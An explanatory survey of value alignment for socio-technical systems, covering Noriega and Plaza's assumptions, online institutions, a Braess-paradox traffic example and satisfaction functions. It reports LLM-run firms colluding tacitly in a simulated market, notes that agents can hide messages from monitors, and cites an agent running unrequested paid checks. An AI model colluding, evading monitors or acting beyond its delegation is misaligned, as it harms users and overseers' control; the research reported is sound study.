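# The value alignment problem in socio-technical systems: making values measurable

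## Value alignment when people and machines act in the same system

The value alignment problem is how to design artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose behaviour accords with human values. Researchers most often pose it for one machine at a time, such as a chatbot or a household robot. But many machines now work alongside people, companies and public bodies in larger systems such as online marketplaces, hospital services and road networks. The outcomes of these systems depend on the combined actions of all participants, and a line of research in computer science tries to quantify how well each system as a whole serves the values of the people it affects.

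That research starts from a short text that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published on the website Edge in 2014. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed fears of a machine takeover as a kind of religion. Russell worried about machines that are good at making decisions, as judged by whatever goal the designer wrote down, and his worry had little to do with machines becoming conscious. Suppose a program optimises a function of n variables and the goal mentions only k of them. The program will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For example, a program that routes cars for the shortest travel time may send a thousand of them past somebody's bedroom window, because its goal has no term for noise.

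Russell proposed changing the field's aim: "we need to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He added that the problem would need to be solved even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate among people. Noriega and Plaza adopt this formulation in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, but instead of proof they require only an objective way to tell how far a system's behaviour accords with a stated set of values.

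### From one machine to many participants

Russell's phrase does not specify whose values count. With one machine and one user this seldom matters much, because the user sets the task and can usually tell whether the result is what she wanted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes that situation with a model from economics, in which a "principal" hands a task to an "agent". Things can go wrong because the agent's goal differs from the principal's or, even when the goals match, because the principal cannot see or check what the agent did. LaCroix adds that there are usually several principals, which the one-user picture hides. A system can perform almost perfectly, in full view, and still favour one group at the expense of the others. LaCroix would therefore ask of any system whether it is "aligned enough, for whom,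 and at what cost".

A road network is a socio-technical system, meaning that its results depend on people, organisations and technology acting together. It has thousands of decision-makers, and none of them produces the traffic alone. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Whether citizens are treated fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. Two agencies using the same software could therefore differ in how fairly they treat citizens.

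"Agent" has a wider meaning here than in economics. It covers any person or program that acts inside the system and decides for itself what to attempt. An AI system has autonomy when it decides how to act without a human directly intervening in that decision. Autonomy comes in degrees, as the levels of automation for self-driving vehicles suggest. For the design of a whole system, though, the important fact is that participants, human or artificial, choose for themselves whether to enter and what to try once inside (Noriega and Plaza, *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*), so a designer cannot simply program the outcome.

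### A city's traffic

Noriega and Plaza's running example is a city where human-driven and self-driving vehicles share the roads. Residents want traffic that flows and makes little noise. Drivers and passengers want to travel safely and without delay, and car makers want a reliable, growing market. A city authority wants to regulate the traffic in a way that works and that people like.

All of these wishes can fail at once, even though they look compatible. Suppose 4,000 cars cross the city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a stretch of ring road. The southern route follows another stretch of ring road and then crosses a second narrow bridge. Each stretch of ring road takes 45 minutes however many cars use it, and each bridge takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The cars split evenly, 2,000 to a route, so everyone needs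 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then somebody's navigation software finds a two-minute link through residential streets that joins the first bridge to the second. The first car to cross both bridges this way needs 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes. Drivers switch to this route, and so do the self-driving cars, since their makers programmed them to pick the fastest route for the passenger. Switching saves time whatever the others do, because even with all 4,000 cars on a bridge, the bridge and the link together take 42 minutes, while the stretch of ring road they replace takes 45. Once everyone has switched, the journey takes 40 + 2 + 40 = 82 minutes, which is 17 minutes longer than before. A car that goes back to its old route on its own needs 85 minutes.

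Nobody in this story acted against their own values. The drivers looked for the quickest way to work, the makers served their customers, and the authority kept its streets open to all. Residents took the short cut too when they drove. The result is a longer journey for every driver, 4,000 cars a morning in the residential streets, cars that deliver a worse trip than they used to, and a network that does the authority no credit. No machine malfunctioned, and each self-driving car did just what the person inside it wanted. (Traffic researchers know the effect as Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess.)

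The effect of the link depends on the number of cars. With 1,000 cars instead of 4,000, the journey takes 50 minutes without the link and 22 minutes with it. Drivers now gain 28 minutes and residents lose their quiet, so the two groups do want different things, and adding up minutes cannot settle which group should get its way. The software and the streets are the same in both cases, so inspecting the software would not show which case the city is in.

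The authority could close the link to through traffic, which at 4,000 cars would bring everyone back to 65 minutes. Such a closure is a norm, meaning a rule that permits, forbids, requires, rewards or penalises actions in the system. Participants can break a norm, which distinguishes it from a physical barrier such as a wall across the street. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, stress that people and programs may depart from a norm if they can justify it, and that some disobedience may be good for a system.

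Norms are one part of governance, which steers participants to limit risk and promote what people value. Besides setting norms, a city can change which actions are possible (by building a wall, for example), publish information such as live travel times, or put its own agents, such as traffic officers, on the road.

Ajmeri and colleagues observe that existing measures for norms concentrate on compliance rates and the cost of enforcement. Compliance is easy to count, but a high rate does not show that governance is good. In the 82-minute city, compliance is perfect because no rule forbids the short cut. Where a rule does exist, people may comply out of conviction or only because they fear the fine.

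### What a value is

Saying that the traffic serves people's values badly requires an account of what a value is. Most of the papers that McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* take theirs from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to feelings and motivate people to act. Values apply across actions and situations. Someone who cares about security cares about it at home, at work and on the road, whereas a norm concerns something specific, such as driving down a certain street. People also rank their values by importance. Almost any action affects more than one value, so what a person does depends on the trade-off among the relevant values. People usually make these trade-offs without much thought, and they tend to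 notice their values when an action would serve one and damage another.

Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values and arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and change, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence, which concern the welfare of others. The tenth value, hedonism, is between stimulation and achievement and has elements of both.

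In the traffic example, a driver who ranks self-direction high will dislike a system that dictates her route, and a neighbour who puts security first will want the street closed. They may hold both values and differ only in how they rank them. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, so a resident who takes the short cut in the morning and signs a petition against it in the evening is not necessarily confused.

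This account appeals to people who want to compute things because, if values rank possible situations by preference, one can compare the situation with the link open and the situation with it closed. McKinlay and colleagues give much the same explanation for the popularity of Schwartz's theory, which has good empirical support and a structure that is easy to implement in a machine. Ease of implementation seems a weak reason for choosing a theory of what people care about, and they warn that the alternatives remain under-explored. Schwartz's theory also describes what moves people, including power as well as benevolence, without establishing which of its residents' motives a city ought to serve. That is a matter for ethics or politics, and "human values" in Russell's sentence can easily be read as either the motives people have or the ones that ought to be served.

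### Where the measuring began, and what "alignment" means now

The quantitative approach grew out of research on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how several agents, each with its own goals, interact. Researchers in that field were already writing norms in formal languages that a program can process. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues noticed that online communities of humans and AI programs begin to behave like ordinary human societies as the programs grow more autonomous, and concluded that these communities also need dependable governance. They proposed "conscientious design", which uses categories of values to help designers work out what matters to stakeholders (those who commission, build, use or are affected by a system).

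The 2023 workshop paper *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions* proposed using online institutions, a class of multi-agent system, to approach the whole problem. An online institution controls who can take part, routes all participants' actions through its interface and enforces its rules on them. Because the rules are explicit and all actions pass through the interface, a researcher can change a rule and observe what else changes.

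Other researchers use "value alignment" to mean quite different things, and McKinlay and colleagues tried to map the differences. They searched a large database of scientific publications and found 734 papers. After screening these and following up references, they kept 172 and analysed 85 of them in full. In some papers, alignment means that the machine's objective function, the formula it tries to maximise, agrees with the human's. McKinlay and colleagues trace this reading to 2016 work by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others on machines that learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it. Other papers give a broad aim but little guidance on reaching it. Serramia and colleagues, and Sierra and colleagues, mean a fit between norms and values. Several papers do not define the term. The screening was meant to keep only papers that tried to define it, so the wider literature is probably vaguer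 still.

Whether the 82-minute morning counts as aligned depends on the definition of alignment. Every car is aligned if alignment means that each machine pursues its user's objective, but the traffic is misaligned if it means that the norms serve people's values, because closing one street would help everybody and the rules leave it open.

McKinlay and colleagues propose treating alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, in which people express abstract values, apply them in particular contexts and correct the result as values change. They also distinguish three terms that researchers tend to mix up. Values are general and abstract, goals are what values become in a given context, and preferences are priorities among options. The process view is right that no system stays aligned by itself, since both the stakeholders and their values change, but it provides no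 test for whether a particular system is aligned at a given moment. The fit between norms and values is a more workable idea for that purpose, and attempts to calculate alignment for a whole system mostly build on it.

The survey has limits that matter especially for this subject. It appeared in March 2026, but its search ended in November 2023 and covered only English-language papers classed as computer science. Only one person coded the texts. For the full analysis, the team also preferred papers about implementation to papers about governance, so arguments like LaCroix's would tend to be left out.

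Even so, it is hard to dismiss the finding that most of the papers study what Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues call micro value alignment, which holds between two agents, typically one human and one machine. Macro value alignment, which involves more than two agents and works through mechanisms such as norms, gets far less attention, although multi-agent research has plenty to offer on how norms arise. McKinlay and colleagues also found no standard scenarios for comparing methods. Researchers mostly built a new simulation for each paper or reused one of their own. McKinlay's team suspects this was partly because researchers could not tell whether someone else's scenario tested the same thing.

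## Stating the problem for a system with limits and enforceable rules

Before calculating how well a system serves people's values, someone has to decide where the system ends, whose values count and which rules it can enforce. Noriega and Plaza settle these points by assumption. They treat value alignment as the problem of designing one particular system to accord with one particular list of values. They leave aside whether AI in general will accord with human values. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values* they number their assumptions, which is helpful because each one makes some calculation possible and can fail independently of the others.

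### Five assumptions about the problem

Under Vap.1 ("Vap" stands for "value alignment problem"), designers build values into a specific system with a known field of use and named stakeholders, who take part in the design. A value such as safety can be measured only once the system is specified. In city traffic it can mean few accidents and traffic violations, while in a hospital's booking service it would mean something else. Noriega and Plaza expect every system to have at least an owner who commissions it and decides whether it stays in operation, a builder who answers for its technical quality, and users. In the traffic example, the city is the owner, and the users include residents, drivers and car makers. The city would like the system to be safe, cheap and popular, while car makers would like it to be easy to comply with and to favour self-driving cars over ordinary ones.

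Vap.2 divides the work into a cycle of choosing values, embedding them in the system and assessing the result. The assessment informs the next round of changes, so a designer can compare the system with and without a given rule. A city that stopped after choosing its values could not tell whether its traffic reflected them.

Vap.3 makes the values explicit in a list. Two analysts with the same list and data can then check each other's scores, and a resident who finds quiet missing from the list can object. Without a list, nobody can tell whether a design failed or succeeded at something else. Russell's routing program, for example, performed very well on its goal while sending a thousand cars past a bedroom.

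Vap.4, the most demanding of the five assumptions, holds that there is an objective way to determine how far a system accords with a value. Noriega and Plaza meet it with satisfaction functions, which score each state of the system. If the assumption holds, the city and its residents can measure how much a street closure raises or lowers alignment, instead of only exchanging opinions about whether it helped.

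Vap.5 adds that several values usually apply at once and must be assessed together. This rules out maximising quiet by closing every street. Vap.5 does not specify how much speed a given amount of quiet is worth. In the city with 1,000 cars, where drivers gain and residents lose, the result of the assessment depends entirely on that trade-off.

This all assumes that the stakeholders can agree on the values, what each value means in the system and how to score it. Noriega and Plaza accept that they may not, and that failing to agree on even the list and order of values may end the system. The stakeholders also have unequal power. In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues give users' values precedence when a running system is evaluated, but the owner decides whether to release it and every later version. Because the owner can switch the system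 off, any consensus is probably closer to a negotiated contract than to a shared view of the good.

### Free participants and fixed rules

The second group of assumptions (SS) describes the social system itself. A system has a boundary and controls who is active inside it (SS.1), so an analyst can list the participants at any moment and trace a change to somebody's action. If outsiders could act unrecorded, the analyst might not be able to tell why the safety score fell. Participants may be people or programs (SS.2), so one set of rules and one score can cover traffic that mixes human drivers and self-driving cars. An analysis of the self-driving cars alone would miss the human drivers who crowd the same bridges.

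Under SS.3, participants have the autonomy described earlier, and the system cannot see their reasoning. According to *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions*, this condition is meant to allow for participants who may be incompetent or malevolent, or may work for different principals. It makes calculation harder, but without it the participants would be mere components, and the results would describe a city in which nobody chooses a route.

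Two further assumptions make such a system open to analysis all the same. The system provides capabilities and enforces constraints on their use (SS.4), so the designer has rules to vary. And only attempts that comply with those capabilities and constraints can affect the system (SS.5). The 2023 paper gives this a mathematical form. The state at time *t* is a point $s_t$ in a space

$$S = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n,$$

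where each $D_i$ contains the possible readings of one observable fact, such as the number of cars on a bridge. An action is a partial function on this space, meaning that it has a result in some states and none in others. If a participant attempts action *a*, then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} a(s_t) & \text{if the rules allow } a \text{ in } s_t,\\ s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula does not include the participant's motives. Suppose the city puts a gate on the residential link between the two bridges and issues 400 permits a morning, each good for one trip. Each permitted trip raises the count of admitted cars by one, and any other attempt leaves it unchanged. The count therefore never passes 400, however selfish or confused the drivers may be, and residents can rely on that limit without predicting how drivers will behave.

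Journey times, however, depend on which routes drivers choose. If all 400 permit holders use the link and the other 3,600 drivers split evenly between the two old routes, each bridge carries 2,200 cars and takes 22 minutes. Permit holders then need 46 minutes and everyone else 67. But the even split is a guess. If all 3,600 chose the northern route, they would need 85 minutes. The rules determine which states the city can reach, but predicting which of those states will occur on a given day also requires a model of the drivers.

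Taken literally, SS.5 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that participants can break a norm, since a speeding car plainly affects the road. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, draw on a distinction from older research between regimentation and enforcement. Under regimentation, the system makes a forbidden act impossible, as the gate does. Under enforcement, the act can happen, and the system monitors for it and attaches a penalty. SS.5 can still hold if the system recognises speeding as an event with a known consequence, such as a fine, but the analysis then depends on how reliably the cameras detect speeding.

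The last two assumptions are that designers can build values into the decision-making of artificial agents in the system (Gov.1) and into the mechanisms that coordinate all participants (Gov.2). Gov.1 lets designers work out what an agent with given values would choose. Without it, every improvement has to come from outside the agents. Gov.2 lets them work out how a rule affects participants nobody designed, including every human in the city. Without Gov.2, the authority could only ask car makers for more considerate cars, and the first car to avoid the residential streets would get its passenger to work three minutes later than everybody else.

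### Online institutions

The systems that fit these assumptions best are online institutions, which imitate conventional institutions such as the auction house. By definition, an online institution is open (participants come and go, and nobody knows beforehand who will take part), hybrid (participants include both people and software), situated in a real social and technical setting, and online. It is regulated, since it declares and enforces constraints on all interactions. It is also state-based, meaning that all participants share one state, which only recognised actions and events can change.

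The seventh feature consists of two requirements. The "dialogical stance" requires every interaction to be a message that passes through the interface and performs an act, just as calling out a price at an auction makes a bid. This lets the institution filter every attempted interaction. The "observability stance" requires the state at any moment to be a finite set of observable facts, so that a change in it leaves a trace.

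City traffic, Noriega and Plaza's own example, meets the first requirement poorly because driving down a street, unlike applying for a permit, is not a message. Gates and sensors can turn some physical events into inputs, but where they are missing, changes on the road don't change the official state. A ticket shop or a ride-hailing app fits the definition much better.

To keep track of such gaps, designers of online institutions use a model with three parts: world, institution and technology. The world is the fragment of reality that matters to the system. The institution is an abstract description of that fragment, including its natural limits and the artificial "rules of the game". The technology is the hardware and software that run the system. *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) uses Uber to illustrate the links between the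 parts. When a customer signals in the app that a pick-up is not taking place, the system may ignore the signal because the driver is about to arrive, or it may tell the customer that another driver is on the way. The rules also affect the world, for instance when passengers' ratings influence which driver gets the next job.

The three parts have to change together, which the 2023 paper calls cohesiveness. When a car passes the gate, the institution's count should go up by one and the database should gain one record. If the sensor mistakes a cyclist for a car, any alignment score computed from the database will be based on traffic that differs slightly from the city's real traffic. The paper also requires integrity (only admitted participants get an interface, and data stay uncorrupted) and compatibility with the surrounding law, technical standards and social practice.

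Engineers built systems that enforce rules on agents long before today's AI agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion to the paper by Bracale Syrnikov's team with the same main title, describes two tools for the older "electronic institutions". Designers used ISLANDER to specify the roles, rules and permitted exchanges. AMELI enforced them while the system ran, relaying the agents' interactions and applying sanctions. Neither tool needed access to an agent's internals. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) contrasts this approach with GovSim, a test in which language models share a common resource. GovSim's results collapse with weaker models, and its environment enforces none of the outcomes it scores.

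Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared announcing a rule with enforcing it. They placed two firms, each run by a large language model (LLM), in a simulated market for several goods. In every round the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Earlier work had shown that such firms learn to divide the market between them, each specialising in some goods, without communicating. The team tested three versions of the market. The first was ungoverned, the second added a written ban on collusion to the firms' instructions, and the third had a public file of rules and sanctions. In the third version, one program derived evidence of collusion from the public market results and another applied the consequences listed in the file. Neither program altered the firms' choices.

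Each version ran 90 times, across six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in half of the ungoverned runs and in 5.6% of the runs with enforced rules, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement. This is good evidence for the assumption behind SS.4, that a system can steer participants whose reasoning it cannot inspect. But the conditions were favourable, since the market was small and its monitor had access to every result. The paper describes monitoring as a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where violations are hard to detect.

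### The instruments, street by street

Governance instruments differ in how much choice they leave to participants. The firmest instrument is to change which actions are possible. Users of an online platform cannot take an action that the platform does not provide, and the gate on the link restricts drivers almost as completely. Nobody has to catch offenders, but a gate also stops drivers who have an excellent reason to go through. Changing which actions are possible can also mean adding options, such as a bus lane or a way to book a shared ride.

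Norms are more flexible. Noriega and Plaza suggest requiring self-driving cars to carry recorders whose data are open to inspection, and subsidising shared rides. Some norms state when an action is allowed and what follows from it, as a toll does. Others set out a procedure, such as requiring a self-driving car to earn a certificate of good conduct before it may enter the centre. All of them need someone or something to check whether participants comply.

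Drivers who are given information still choose their own route. Live travel times would help them after an accident on one of the bridges, but would have no effect on the 82-minute morning, because the display would correctly show the short cut as the fastest route.

The agents a city sends in can be traffic officers or machines, such as a fleet of buses that it programs itself. Software agents with this role have existed for decades. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes "norm-enforcer" agents that watch the others and fine or exclude offenders, and contrasts them with LLM agents that check their own conduct against written principles. Such a self-check may work well, but it happens inside the participant, where the system has no access.

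Noriega and Plaza list one more device, the critical state, which the system must always reach or never enter. Gridlock, for example, is a state a city should never enter, and traffic lights that stop admitting cars to a bridge once it is full would rule it out.

Designers rarely get the mix right on the first try. Noriega and colleagues describe how the company behind the online game League of Legends dealt with abuse between teammates. It began with juries of selected players, replaced them with automated sanctions that players criticised as opaque, and later added rewards for good behaviour. Critics still complain that the company alone decides what counts as honourable play.

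### What happens beyond the boundary

A system's boundary makes calculation possible by leaving things out. Noriega and colleagues use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who are affected by a system but neither use it nor take part in its decisions. In their example of an imaginary online shop for train tickets, these include the inhabitants of the cities where the trains stop. The heuristics require the design to account explicitly for the values of direct stakeholders, but not those of indirect stakeholders. This may do little harm in a ticket shop, but a platform for holiday flats could score very well with hosts and guests while noise keeps the neighbours awake, because the system's state includes bookings and ratings but not noise.

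Russell's difficulty also applies to the choice of what the state records, because a system whose state includes only some of the facts can push whatever is left out to extremes. Designers can add an effect such as noise to the state after someone complains, but the assumptions do not specify in advance which outside effects to include.

Participants can also coordinate outside the system. Two car makers could agree by telephone to keep their vehicles off each other's preferred streets, and the traffic system would receive only ordinary route requests. The firms in the simulated market did not need a separate channel, since each could infer enough about the other from the quantities it produced. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could detect the result because dividing a market affects public figures. Agents can also hide messages in innocent-looking text, and a monitor could not detect collusion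 whose effects fall outside the recorded state.

### Agents that act for their owners on the open web

The assumptions all fail for an AI agent that books travel, moves money or writes emails across many websites. No single interface handles all its actions, no single state records their effects, and no one party sets the rules. Each website's operator may find nothing wrong with the part it handles. Noriega and Plaza call this agency "in the wild" and approach it through risk management and law.

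They distinguish delegated from undelegated agency. In delegated agency, an owner enables and entitles the agent to act on her behalf, and she is responsible for what it does. In undelegated agency, the agent takes actions with real consequences that neither its owner nor its supplier told it to take, so it is accountable to no principal. If a travel assistant books a holiday flat that is listed on a booking site but does not exist, the owner may have misused the assistant, the assistant may have malfunctioned, or the site may be at fault.

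Some conventional methods help: owners can set a credit limit, insurers can cover some of the loss, and investigators can trace the causes of an accident and share out the cost. These methods are not enough when the agent's own decision was the cause. Noriega and Plaza expect that it may then be extremely difficult to establish who is liable. They do not think that making the agent a legal person would remove the problem, and they doubt that legislators could enforce rules on who is responsible for an agent. The problem affects measurement as well as compensation, because an alignment score needs somebody's values to score against, and with undelegated agency it is unclear whose values those should be.

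*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an early study of how people hand work to such agents. It examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The team collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between the end of January and late April 2026. A language model picked out the first-person accounts, and a second pass labelled each one with the value at stake, the part or "aspect" of the agent concerned, whether the agent's use had met the value and, where mentioned, the outcome for the user. The scheme had 21 values, 18 aspects and nine outcomes, and the analysis covered 73,093 posts.

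Users described the value at stake as met in 54.6% of these posts. The rate was 77.3% for values centred on the user's autonomy, 44.4% for those about what the agent may access, and 42.8% for those about who can use it. Resource accounting, which covers what the agent consumes and what it charges for, had the lowest rate of all 18 aspects, at 35.3%. One user had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day on whether anything was scheduled. Nobody had asked for those checks, so they are a minor example of undelegated action.

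The rates also varied with the outcome. Users reported the value as met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, 34.7% of posts about the resources it used, 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising it, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. A post about a "burden" or a "risk" is a complaint almost by definition, which makes the contrast less striking.

Relative to how often each aspect came up overall, values clustered around the conditions users set on delegated work. These covered the agent's spending, its access to files and accounts, its logs, the steps that needed the user's approval, and its installation. Ma and colleagues call this relation between a value and the condition that expresses it "value-sensitive delegation". The relation also depends on when the user can still change the condition. For example, one user let the agent prepare messages freely under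 a single standing rule, "nothing sends without a human".

In the terms used here, these owners were building very small institutions, each with one participant. Consistent with this, the researchers recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. This applies SS.5 to a household budget. The ceiling protects the owner but not the stranger who receives the agent's emails, and such strangers were unlikely to appear in a sample of users' own accounts.

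The study has other weaknesses. Its sample consists of early adopters who chose to post, and one prolific user may account for many of the posts. The human coders who checked the labels saw the model's answers first, and they checked the same 400 posts used to develop the scheme. Agreement was high overall but varied between categories, so the percentages for rare categories are not very reliable.

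### A restricted class, but a large one

Proponents of this approach acknowledge that it covers only part of the value alignment problem, but argue that this part is large and growing. *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions* names Uber and Amazon as existing examples of the systems it covers, and Noriega and Plaza add Airbnb and the management of outpatient services in a large hospital. The 2023 paper also claims that aligning an online institution involves the same requirements as the full problem, but that they can be stated precisely.

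The first half of the reply is convincing, with one qualification. Uber is an online institution only for what passes through the app, so a driver and a passenger who agree on a cash trip have left it. Most real examples probably count as online institutions for only some of their effects. The second half claims more than the assumptions support. Choosing, embedding and assessing values may well be necessary everywhere, but somebody already controls entry to an online institution, while establishing that control on the open web is a large part of the difficulty.

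Noriega and Plaza also propose building regulated online environments around agents so that they are no longer in the wild. In the imaginary ticket shop, the travel agencies are software agents. Noriega and colleagues have each agent post a bond before trading, to cover the harm it might do, and pay a fine for any mishap. Whoever put up the bond has accepted responsibility in advance, which avoids much of the argument over delegation. This works as long as the agents cannot sell the same tickets somewhere that requires no bond.

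## Turning a value into a measurable quantity

Suppose the city has put safety on its list of values and now has to choose between two rules for a busy junction. To compare the rules, it needs a number for each, which takes four steps. The city selects the value, interprets it for this system, finds observable facts that indicate how well the system meets it, and computes a score from those facts. The city might interpret safety as few people getting hurt. The indicator might then be the number of accidents in the past year that sent someone to hospital, and the score might fall by a tenth with each one.

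Noriega and Plaza apply the same steps to a city's water supply. Their label is sustainability, and their indicator is average water use per person, which the policy should reduce to an agreed volume. They point out that a household may not care about sustainability. Its water use still counts, because the indicator measures what happens in the system, not motives.

Researchers often skip some of these steps. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper with the behaviour it aimed for, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". Many papers also left unclear which values the behaviour should serve, whose judgement counted and why the chosen measure was suitable. The annotators used only titles and abstracts, so some papers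 may be clearer in the main text, but Dönmez and Falenska found similar gaps in the papers they read closely.

### What the calculation assumes about values

*Addressing the Value Alignment Problem Through Online Institutions* lists six assumptions about values. Values motivate goals, legitimise goals, justify actions, and provide criteria for preferring one state of the world to another. They also depend on context, and several may apply at once and conflict.

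Most of these matter at the junction. Because values motivate goals, the city can replace "safety" with something definite, such as at most five serious accidents a year. Because values also legitimise goals, it can reject an easier target such as fewer accident reports, which a concern for safety would not support. Preferences between states let the city say that one year was safer than another. Context and conflict already came up in Vap.1 and Vap.5.

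The scoring does not use the assumption that values justify actions. Noriega and Plaza leave it out of their list and say instead that actions contribute to values by changing the state of the world. In their list an act matters only through its results, whereas the longer list allows a value to count for or against an act in itself.

### The objective stance

Vap.4 requires an objective assessment of alignment instead of Russell's proof. The objective stance makes this possible by assuming that one can measure alignment with a value from the system's observable state. Noriega and Plaza divide this assumption into two claims: that the state is observable, and that one can tell from it how well the system satisfies the value. Such an assessment is much weaker than a proof because its score covers only the states someone has examined or simulated, while a proof could cover every state the system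 might reach.

The 2023 paper argues briefly for the stance in a footnote. The state of an online institution is a finite set of observable facts. Values give preferences between states of the world, so each value ranks the institution's states. Designers can then set goals of reaching high-ranking states, and the value both motivates and legitimises those goals. How far the system achieves them indicates how well it serves the value.

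Values rank states of the world, but the record may leave out facts that affect the ranking, as the platform for holiday flats left out noise. If a noisy night and a quiet one leave identical entries, any function of the record gives them the same score. The stance therefore needs the further assumption that the record includes everything the value depends on.

A preference ordering also does not determine a numerical score for each state. The ordering may be incomplete, because someone may be unable to say whether a year with one death and no injuries was safer than a year with forty broken bones and no deaths. Even a complete and consistent ordering determines only the order of the scores. For three states, the scores 0, 1 and 2 represent it as well as 0, 1 and 100 do, so somebody still has to decide how large the differences between scores are before "degree of satisfaction" means anything.

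So the stance does not follow from the assumptions about values by themselves, but it is coherent if we add a complete enough record and an agreed scale. "Objective" then means only that anyone can recompute the score from the function and the data. Stakeholders choose the function by agreement.

### Scores, thresholds and forbidden states

A goal satisfaction function gives each state a score for how well it meets one goal. Take two goals for safety at the junction: few serious accidents, and few accidents of any kind. If $x$ is the number of serious accidents in the past year and $y$ the number of all accidents, the city could use

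$$f_1(s) = 1 - \frac{x}{10}, \qquad f_2(s) = 1 - \frac{y}{50},$$

with zero as the lowest possible score. A value satisfaction function combines the scores for the goals into one score for the value. The simplest choice here is the average, $F(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}f_1(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}f_2(s)$.

Each goal also has an aspiration level, the lowest score at which it counts as met. If the city sets both levels at 0.5, it accepts up to five serious accidents and up to 25 accidents in all. The 2023 paper offers these thresholds as a "pragmatic compromise" that limits conflict between stakeholders' goals. A city can satisfy everybody more easily if it must reach 0.5 on several goals than if it must maximize each one. But progress isn't recorded unless it crosses the threshold, so a fall from 24 accidents to 3 doesn't change whether the goal is met.

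Now suppose the city tries each rule for a year.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | 4 | 6 |
| All accidents | 30 | 20 |
| Score for few serious accidents | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score for few accidents of any kind | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rule A is safer when measured by serious accidents, rule B is safer when measured by all accidents, and they tie on the average. Each rule meets only one of the two aspiration levels, so a city that insists on both levels should look for a third rule.

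The tie depends on a judgement that nobody made openly, that one serious accident is as bad as six minor ones. An extra serious accident raises both counts and lowers the average by 0.06, while an extra minor accident lowers it by 0.01. This ratio comes only from the 10 and the 50 in the denominators. If the city thinks a serious accident is worse than six minor ones, it should prefer rule A.

Some demands can't be traded off in this way. For these, Noriega and Plaza suggest interpreting the value as a critical state. The satisfaction function then returns only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", perhaps with "indifferent" for all other states. For example, it would be unacceptable for two crossing streams of traffic to have green lights at once. No number of quick journeys can make up for that, and the controller can be designed to prevent it. Such a guarantee is realistic only for states that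 the system itself controls, which excludes fatal collisions because drivers play a part in causing them.

### From scores to preferences

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, start from comparisons between states. Their preference function

$$\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s') \in [-1, 1]$$

expresses how much a person or program $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$. A positive number means that $\alpha$ prefers $s'$, a negative number means that $\alpha$ prefers $s$, and zero means indifference.

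The preference should depend only on properties that matter for the value. For equality between men and women, equal pay and equal parental leave are relevant, but the general level of engineers' salaries is not. Sierra and colleagues require the preference to depend on how well each state satisfies the relevant properties, and leave the exact form to later work. The obvious candidate is subtraction. If $F_v$ is a satisfaction function with scores between 0 and 1, then

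$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s, s') = F_v(s') - F_v(s)$$

always lies between −1 and 1. Going from rule A's year to rule B's gives −0.2 if only serious accidents count, 0.2 if the city counts all accidents alike, and 0 for the average.

Sierra and colleagues describe the quantity they compare as both a probability and a degree of satisfaction, but these are different. On the scale above, a year with five serious accidents scores 0.5. If the score is a probability, an even chance of a year with no serious accidents also scores 0.5. Few people would call the two equally safe without asking what the other outcome is.

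Subtraction works for their strictest reading of equality, which concerns two players who accumulate winnings $x$ and $y$ in a repeated game:

$$\mathrm{Prf}(s, s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}.$$

Each fraction measures inequality, so the preference is positive when inequality falls. A more self-interested reading multiplies the equality of the new state by the player's own relative gain. Under this reading, a move from winnings of (6, 6) to (12, 6) scores 0.25 for the first player, and the move back scores −0.5. If preferences were calculated by subtracting the score of one state from the score of another, the two would cancel, so no scoring of single states could produce these preferences. A preference function can therefore express more than a satisfaction function, though it is doubtful whether anyone would want preferences under which moving to a state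 and back counts as a net loss.

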